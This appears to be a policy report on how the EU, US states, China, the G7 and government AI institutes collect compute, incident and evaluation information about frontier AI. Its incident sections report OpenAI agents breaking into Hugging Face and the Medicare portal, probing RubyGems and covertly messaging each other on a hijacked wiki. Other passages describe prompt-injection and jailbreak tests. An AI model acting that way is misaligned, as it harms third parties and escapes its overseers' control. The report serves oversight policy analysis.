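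## Company reports required by current laws and by the G7 code

The European Union requires the kind of report that the United States stopped requiring in January 2025. A company that offers a large general-purpose model in Europe must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, about the model, wherever the company is based. American developers must therefore give the Commission information about their training compute that no federal rule requires them to give the US government.

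### Notifying the Commission of large models

The duty applies to models above the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Developers have two weeks to notify the Commission after they reach the threshold or can reasonably foresee reaching it, according to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*. A company that plans a run well ahead should give notice before training ends. A company that decides on a short run the day it starts might not give notice until it reaches the threshold.

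Developers can use the notification to argue that a model lacks "high-impact capabilities", or that it has them but poses no systemic risk, as Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers* explains.

All developers of general-purpose models must also document certain information and provide it to the authorities or to companies that build on their models (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)). Annex XI of the Act requires the technical documentation to include the compute used for training, training time and known or estimated energy consumption. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request this documentation.

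Together, these figures allow a simple check. The cluster of 10,000 H100s needs about 350 hours to perform 10²⁵ operations and draws about 10 megawatts, so the run should use roughly

350 hours × 10 megawatts = 3,500 megawatt-hours.

If a developer declared 10²⁵ operations but ten times the energy that many operations should need, the mismatch would need explaining. But a company that wanted to hide a run could adjust both figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including those about compute.

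The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. In that year the AI Office relied on what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to models, restrict sales and impose fines. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them to 1 September and reports more than 30 recipients. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), so it cannot examine many answers in depth.

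The Commission does not appear to have published how many notifications it has received. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months, which gives some idea of how many a complete register should contain. Experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the threshold, which dates from 2023. Raising it would spare some companies paperwork but also remove their models from one of the few compulsory records of large training runs.

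### Serious incidents in Europe

Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities (the full duty is quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act doesn't set a deadline in days. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and most other relevant developers have signed, sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

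Several incidents involving OpenAI's models tested these rules in 2026. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI reported the break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta doubt that the law required a report. A serious incident must involve death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

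The reporting duty also does not cover unreleased models, because it begins when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal research model it had never released. The gap is serious for a government that wants early warning of new capabilities, because developers usually have their most capable models in-house for some time before anyone else can use them.

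In September, independent researchers disclosed a second incident, in which OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case but had received no formal report (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

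In a third case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and exchanged messages there in roughly 18,000 posts. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which cites Reuters, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had reported the incident. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it. Both accounts seem to draw on the same warning from the Commission in early September that reporting was not just a "tick-box". There is no public register for checking whether OpenAI filed a report.

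Even the AI Office may not know the total number of incidents. Uuk reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many there had been and where they had affected the EU. The Commission would not have needed to ask if the existing reports had been complete.

### Passing European reports to other governments

National governments in the EU hear about some AI incidents. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, notes that recent incidents were on the agenda when the AI Board, which represents the member states, met on 17 September. But the national side of the system is behind schedule. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact for supervising the market.

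Governments outside the EU may also be able to obtain this information. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. This provision is an advantage over the confidential American survey under Executive Order 14110. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the United States should use it because the AI Office will hold information that matters to American security. Because the article does not require sharing, even a country with an agreement would receive only what the Commission chose to send.

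Without such arrangements, a foreign government depends on the company to report incidents. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the Australian government, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

### Energy use of European data centres

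A separate EU law, the Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires data centres with a power demand above 500 kilowatts to report every year to a European database. The first reports, covering 2023, were due by 15 September 2024, and later ones by 15 May each year, according to *Data centres are becoming Europe’s most-disclosed infrastructure*. The directive exempts data centres that exclusively serve defence or civil protection.

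The threshold is low enough for monitoring AI. At about one kilowatt each, 500 kilowatts would power roughly 500 H100s. At 40 per cent of their peak, these would take

10²⁵ ÷ (0.4 × 500 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 25 million seconds, or almost ten months,

to reach the AI Act's threshold. Any civilian site in the EU that could do so faster, using similar chips, should be in the database.

Operators report their energy consumption, water use and reuse of waste heat, along with power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the site's total energy divided by the energy its computers use. These figures don't include the number of chips or operations, but they can give a rough upper limit on both. Suppose a site reports 105 gigawatt-hours for the year and a PUE of 1.2. Its computers used 105 ÷ 1.2 = 87.5 gigawatt-hours, an average of about 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100s. The figures don't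 show whether the site has any AI chips or only ordinary servers, such as those used for email.

The returns are too incomplete for such estimates to cover the whole EU. Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe* compares the number of reports received in the first round with the number that the Commission's researchers expected. Czechia supplied none. In Ireland, one of Europe's main locations for data centres, about one in six reported. The foundation knew of no consequences for operators that did not report. Some operators that tried to comply had trouble because they lacked sufficient or accurate data (Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*).

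The Netherlands did better in the second round, with reports from 104 data centres, 24 more than in the first. Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) compares this with three estimates of the country's total, which range from 184 to 289. On these estimates, the reports cover between 36 and 57 per cent of Dutch data centres, although true coverage may be higher because the estimates may include sites too small to have to report. Gaps in the reports are a larger problem, because facilities with 48 per cent of the reported floor space gave no figures for their total energy use or that of their computers. The calculation above is therefore impossible for nearly half of the space.

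Outsiders see even less, because the Commission publishes the data as totals for the EU and for each country, as the industry association EUDCA explains in *Energy Efficiency Directive*. The researcher Papaevangelou asked for data on individual sites, then for an anonymised version after the Commission raised concerns about commercial confidentiality. Anonymised data would suit a study of efficiency, but a foreign government looking for AI data centres needs their locations.

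More information may become public through a rating scheme the Commission plans, under which the database would automatically generate an electronic label for each data centre. A consultation closed on 23 April 2026, and Jones Day's *Green Data Centers Pioneering Energy Efficiency and Sustainability in the EU* (2026) still described the scheme's adoption as expected in June. A public label would at least confirm that a site exists and is large enough to report.

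### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, the main reporting duties now come from individual states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, though it does not require them to report the number. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025).

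The reports are short. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists their contents: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

Few events qualify as critical safety incidents. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the four categories require actual harm. A developer would therefore not have to report the theft of a leading model's weights under those categories unless somebody was hurt. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

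Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold". Sources disagree about why. The broadcaster KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skills, not to provoke deception. They think the hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk, since the incident injured nobody and cost little. Under either reading, a developer would have to investigate an incident thoroughly before knowing whether the law required a report.

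SB 53 also requires large developers to send Cal OES summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A government could learn more from these summaries than from the incident reports, because the summaries cover models the public has never seen. Cal OES may pass incident reports to other state bodies and the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments. From 2027, Cal OES must publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents once a year. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods (2025)).

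New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of an incident, so companies will report the same few events sooner. Fischer and Presta wrote in late November that no known case of an AI agent breaking out had clearly met the threshold for reporting. In New York, a new office within the Department of Financial Services oversees large developers.

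GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that American states and the EU extend their rules to near misses, and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents. With those changes, the rules would have covered the Hugging Face break-in without argument about definitions.

### China's filing and incident rules

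In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. China's rules grew out of its regulation of online content. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator.

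These measures do not cover research systems that the public cannot use. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a model of any size without filing anything under them until it launches a service. The duty to file depends on the service's public influence, not on how much compute the developer used.

Companies must also report illegal content that they find their services producing. Separate cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, apply to network operators in general, including AI companies. Most operators must report a major incident within four hours, or within one hour if it affects critical infrastructure. Chinese officials could therefore learn of a serious breach at an AI laboratory days before officials in California or Brussels would learn of a similar one.

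The CAC publishes lists of the services that have completed the filing and the companies that provide them. The Chinese authorities keep the assessments and incident reports to themselves. A foreign government can learn from the lists which AI products are on the Chinese market, but not how developers trained them or what went wrong.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The most international of these schemes is voluntary. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 group of wealthy democracies launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The G7 then asked the OECD to develop a way to monitor how companies apply the code. The resulting reporting framework opened in February 2025. Organisations answer a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers online.

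The OECD published 25 reports in 2025. It launched a simpler version of the questionnaire in late May 2026 and received 31 reports between June and September (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026, *Inside AI risk management*). Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations follow a practice and read how they describe it. Organisations can report at any time, and the OECD's next analysis will include those that report by 15 January 2027.

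Thirteen companies pledged to take part when the framework opened, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and NTT. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers were not among them. The 2026 version is meant to attract smaller businesses, and companies that use AI models as well as those that build them, so the higher number of reports is weak evidence that more frontier developers are taking part.

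The questions fall into seven themes:

- risk identification and evaluation
- risk management and information security
- transparency reporting
- organisational governance and incident management
- content authentication and provenance
- research and investment
- advancing human and global interests

None of these themes covers compute. A company may mention its training runs or data centres in a written answer, but it is not required to, and the OECD's format has no standard figure for readers to compare. The framework collects descriptions of how companies manage risk. These descriptions change slowly and would not show that a particular training run had begun.

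### Who receives what

The Hiroshima framework shares all the information it collects, but that information includes no compute figures that governments could add up. The AI Act gives the Commission access to compute figures, which other governments can see only if the Commission agrees.

| Regime | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Power to share abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: large models | More than 10²⁵ training operations, reached or foreseen | Evidence about the threshold; compute, training time and energy in the documentation | European Commission | Yes, with countries that have confidentiality agreements |
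| EU AI Act: incidents | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | What happened and possible corrective measures | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Yes, on the same terms |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Data centre with power demand above 500 kilowatts | Energy, water, waste heat and efficiency | European database | National and EU totals are public; the Commission has treated site data as confidential |
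| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident; regular summaries of internal risks | Date, reasons, short description and internal use; risk summaries | Cal OES | Foreign governments not mentioned; anonymised annual reports from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | Little more than a date and brief summary | New York State | No clear route to foreign governments |
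| China's filing and incident rules | Influential public AI service; illegal content; major cybersecurity incident | Security assessment and algorithm details; incident reports | CAC and other Chinese authorities | Names of filed services are public; no known routine sharing of the rest |
| Hiroshima framework | None (voluntary) | Answers on seven themes of risk management | OECD | Not needed, since the reports are public |

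## Joint testing and information exchange among government AI institutes

Governments can test AI models themselves instead of relying only on what companies write about them, and several have set up institutes to do so. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in San Francisco in November 2024 by ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

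The members have published three joint exercises in evaluation, the structured testing of what a model can do or how it behaves. The exercises provided some evidence on whether two governments that test the same model get the same result, which matters for any shared monitoring. They did not measure how much compute developers had used.

### From safety to measurement

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK took over as coordinator. The American institute had been the first chair, according to SIIA, a software industry association.

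The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a move from a narrower concern with safety frameworks to rigorous, comparable methods. A more sceptical reading is that governments were losing interest in safety. Hersey and Yoo's *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (2025) presents the name change as part of a trend. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* notes that the UK's institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name that February.

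The change in practice was smaller than the change in name, because all three exercises, held under the old name, already concentrated on methods. Still, the sceptics have a point, because two months after the change members had not agreed whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm. Without such a theory, institutes could agree on a score but not on whether it indicated a dangerous ability.

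### The three exercises

| Exercise | Models | Tests | Who ran them |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading comprehension, knowledge in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore (language test: US only) |
| February 2025: languages | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia each repeated one language |
| February 2025: cybersecurity | Mistral Large | Cybench and a French benchmark | UK |
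| July 2025: fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations |
| July 2025: cybersecurity | Two unnamed open models | Cybench and Intercode | UK, EU AI Office and Australia |

Members disclosed less about the models with each joint testing exercise. In the first, they named the model and published its scores. In the second, they named the models but did not say which scores belonged to which model. In the third, they withheld the models' names.

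### One model in three laboratories

In the first exercise, which was the most direct comparison, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. All three used the benchmarks GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a set of reading comprehension questions, some of which can't be answered from the text. The scores below, in per cent, are from the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

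| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

For GSM8K, a maths benchmark, every institute showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, yet Singapore at first recorded an error rate of 10.1 per cent, against 3.6 per cent for the United States. The institutes exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to their test setups, which set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different software to extract its final answers.

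A gap of 1.6 points remained between the British and American results. If the published margins are standard errors, the standard error of the difference is √(0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.8 points. The gap is twice that, so chance is a possible but not very likely explanation.

On SQuAD2.0 the institutes deliberately wrote different instructions, and the results were up to 9.4 points apart. The American team spent extra time refining its instructions and asked the model to reason before answering. The benchmark's F1 score combines precision P, here the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer, with recall R, the share of the correct answer that the model included:

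F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

If the correct answer is "Marie Curie" and the model replies "I think it was probably physicist Marie Curie", recall is 1 but precision is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, so the score is 0.4. Telling the model to answer in as few words as possible could raise the score to 1 without improving its reading.

Such choices would matter if a treaty attached duties to a test score. With a threshold of 80 on SQuAD2.0, Llama would have scored above it in the American laboratory and below it in the other two.

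### Human and automated scoring

In the February 2025 exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether two models' safeguards hold in other languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests and had another AI model judge the answers, which members' experts then reviewed. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that on average 85.1 per cent of one model's responses and 73.7 per cent of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks.

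The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of responses in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. Japan's institute examined these disagreements for 400 responses from each model. Its reviewers found 81 of the first model's responses unacceptable, but the judge had accepted 40 of them. For the second model, the judge had accepted 19 of the 30 responses that the reviewers found unacceptable. The judge never rejected a response that the reviewers accepted, so all its errors made the models look safer. Across languages, disagreements were most commonly caused by responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway.

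Human reviewers need a common standard too. Canada's institute assessed the Cantonese responses by the laws and customs relevant to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test misuse made no sense by that standard. For example, Canadian copyright in T. S. Eliot's work had expired in 2016.

Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up affected the results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no figure for the difference, so the repeat tests cannot serve as a second direct comparison between laboratories.

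The cybersecurity part used a common format instead. Members agreed on the prompts in advance, the UK ran all the tests, and everyone examined the logs with Inspect, the UK institute's open-source evaluation software. This left members with much less work reconciling results than in the first exercise.

### Testing agents

The July 2025 exercise tested agents, AI systems that plan and use software tools to carry out tasks. Nine members took part, but the United States did not. In Singapore's half, some tasks openly asked for help with fraud. In others, the request was harmless but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report average pass rates of about 46 per cent for the larger model and 23 per cent for the smaller one in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

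These rates reflect competence as well as safety. An agent failed if it refused an innocent task, and it could pass because it lacked the skill to follow a hidden instruction. Canada's reviewers found that the agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, probably because they had trouble using the translated tools. The reviewers expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

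The report gives two pass rates for the larger model on the same test in English, 57.1 per cent in Canada's part and 60 per cent in France's. The two institutes may have treated unclassifiable responses differently.

In the cybersecurity half of the exercise, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia began with identical settings and then varied them one at a time. Most of the variations made little difference, although the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) stresses that small changes in evaluation design can significantly affect results. The choice of benchmark mattered far more, with both models doing much better on Intercode than on Cybench.

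Chance also mattered. On Intercode, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some of its ten attempts but not in others. If a model solves a task half the time, two institutes that make one attempt each will disagree with a probability of

2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50 per cent.

Repeated attempts reduce this problem, but they don't correct faults in the test itself. One Intercode task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail.

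The report also contains a mistake that readers could not have noticed from its conclusions alone. The conclusions state that Model F became less accurate at higher "temperatures" (settings that make a model's output more random), but the detailed analysis attributes this to Model E, whose average score on Intercode fell by 39 per cent between the lowest and highest settings. Access to underlying data helps readers find such mistakes, and members of the nuclear test-ban system have a right to it.

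### Who runs the tests

The first exercise is the only one for which the network has published clear side-by-side results. Those results differed at first, became similar after the institutes shared their code, but remained far apart where the institutes chose their own instructions. The July 2025 exercise could have provided another comparison, but its main statistical analysis pools the cybersecurity runs and estimates the effects of settings such as temperature, not the effect of which institute ran the test.

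*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the published role of every member in the three exercises. In each exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the July exercise and scored the Kiswahili results, but Singapore ran the tests and supplied the scoring guide. The published records do not show whether these members lacked the means to run the tests or had agreed to specialise. Canada is rich, so a lack of money is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

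When one institute runs all the tests, the results are consistent but errors are harder to find. Singapore's first GSM8K score looked plausible on its own, and the institutes discovered the problem with it because two others had run the same test. Adan and colleagues recommend giving each participant direct access to the models and letting it publish separately, which would make such checks routine.

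There appears to be no published exercise by the whole network after July 2025, but Singapore and South Korea have since run a smaller one together. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how they gave agents 12 routine jobs, such as registering a new employee, to see whether the agents would reveal passwords or send internal information to outsiders. Network members had noticed in July 2025 that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them, and the smaller exercise followed up on that problem.

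### Agreed methods and shared tools

Members exchange methods, software and test questions fairly freely. France contributed one of its internal benchmarks to the February 2025 exercise, and Singapore published the multilingual prompts. The United States did not take part in the July 2025 exercise, but the participants used its public code for running Cybench.

The network has also begun to agree on how to test, and in February 2026 it published eight areas of consensus. The UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says that evaluators should state their objectives in advance, report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat them, check transcripts for faults, and give the uncertainty of their results. These practices respond to problems that arose in the exercises.

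A longer guide followed in July, when members met in Seoul. It covers automated evaluations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its four subjects:

- choosing objectives and benchmarks
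- making results comparable, through both the model's settings and the scoring
- capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and tools until a model performs as well as it can
- running tests, keeping logs and finding bugs

The guide could serve some of the same purposes as certification does for seismic stations, but nobody has to follow it. The network (NAAIMES, 2026) wrote it mainly for third-party evaluators who help businesses and governments decide how to adopt AI. The four subjects do not include the exchange of results between governments.

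Government AI institutes have not yet settled what to share. Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible, with exceptions for effective jailbreaks and for test questions about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats. These exceptions are reasonable, since publishing the material could help attackers or let developers train their models on the test questions. But they cover many of the abilities that governments worry about most, so the institutes would need a confidential channel to check each other's work on them.

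### Results on unreleased models

The joint exercises mostly used models that anyone could download. Evaluations of unreleased models would give other governments earlier warning, but the government that obtains the results generally does not share them.

On 5 May 2026, the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* states that CAISI can test the three companies' models before and after release. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that testing can take place in classified environments, on versions with weaker safeguards or none. Evaluators can use these versions to measure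 capabilities that refusals may hide in the public version.

CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov. Experts from across the US government can take part through a task force called TRAINS. The agreements, as reported, give no similar role to the other nine members of the network.

By 11 May the Commerce Department had already removed the public description of the agreements from its website, and it did not immediately explain why (Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026)).

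The UK and the United States have worked together more closely. In November 2024 they published results from their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) notes that the two institutes ran "separate but complementary tests". This let them cover more ground, but different tests cannot show whether the two institutes would have obtained the same result. Other governments could read the published findings only after Anthropic had released the model.

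### China's absence

The network has no Chinese member, and the published exercises list no Chinese participants. Australian reviewers assessed the Mandarin responses in February 2025. Individual members may have their own contacts with Chinese institutes, but these would not give China a part in the network's agreed methods.

American policy makes Chinese membership unlikely for now. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that one aim of American participation is to "counter authoritarian influence". A Chinese institute would have little reason to entrust its results to a group with that aim.

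CAISI has tested Chinese models without China's help. It examined one from DeepSeek and found it weaker in several respects, including accuracy and security. Any government with enough compute can do the same when a developer publishes a model's weights, so Chinese institutes can test American open models too. Neither side can use this method on a model whose weights are unpublished.

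## What frontier developers share with one another and publish

Developers know far more about their unreleased models than any government does. Since 2025, some have agreed to warn each other about certain dangers. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began publishing measurements of their own progress and letting outside evaluators work in their offices. Nearly all of this is voluntary.

### Warnings about threats

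The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that AI companies support. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

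- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who the attackers may be and how they operate
- capabilities of concern, such as helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting autonomously

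The last category is the most relevant to governments. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in an unreleased model could tell its competitors months before the public hears of it. None of the categories covers training runs, chips or compute.

The Forum's overview does not explain how a warning gets from one company to the others, how quickly, or whether every member receives it. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how anyone would enforce it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have used the agreement to share security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

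The most specific known use of the Frontier Model Forum is to counter adversarial distillation, in which a developer sends large numbers of questions to a competitor's model and trains its own model on the answers. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026 that they were using the Forum to exchange methods for detecting such copying by Chinese companies. Sharing this information makes sense because a copier can spread its questions across several companies' models, so no single company sees them all.

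The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* says a copied model can achieve up to 80 or 90 per cent of the original's performance with considerably less compute. If that is right, distillation also weakens compute thresholds, because a developer could obtain a very capable model without reaching one. But the companies have a commercial interest in making copying look widespread, so a foreign government would want to see their logs before relying on their accusations.

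Competition law can allow exchanges of this kind. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually technical and differs from information about prices or business plans. Details of a jailbreak are technical in the same way, while the date and size of a competitor's next training run look much more like a business plan.

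The Forum's scheme most closely resembles the information sharing and analysis centres that American banks, power companies and hospitals have used for years. A member that is attacked sends its centre technical details, such as the address of a malicious server, which the centre can pass on without naming the victim. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) acknowledges that threat intelligence is more mature in cybersecurity and calls for clearer legal protections for sharing in AI.

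The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a similar centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. It would share information about AI security threats across American critical infrastructure, so it would not give other governments a view of AI development.

The Forum's brief also says that a developer may choose to tell its government about a new capability or early test results. It describes these exchanges as informal and based on mutual agreement, unlike the incident reports that some laws require.

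### Pretraining loss

A warning covers a single danger, but OpenAI has published a measure of its overall progress. It appeared on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki (2026) admitted that the data would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

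Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Later training, much of it by reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers), teaches the model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage. If a test text has N tokens, and the model gives the correct token at each position a probability of p₁, p₂ and so on, then

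loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N.

A lower loss is better, and a model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would have a loss of zero. The loss is also called log-perplexity.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are losses per token, as in the formula, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token rose from e^−0.99, or 37 per cent, to e^−0.76, or 47 per cent.

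The essay covers 13 models, all tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.70 to 0.68. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take

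0.06 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 2.7 years at the old rate, or

0.06 ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.4 years, about five months, at the new one.

Outsiders could not have made this calculation before OpenAI released the data. It is still uncertain how far to trust the bend in the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

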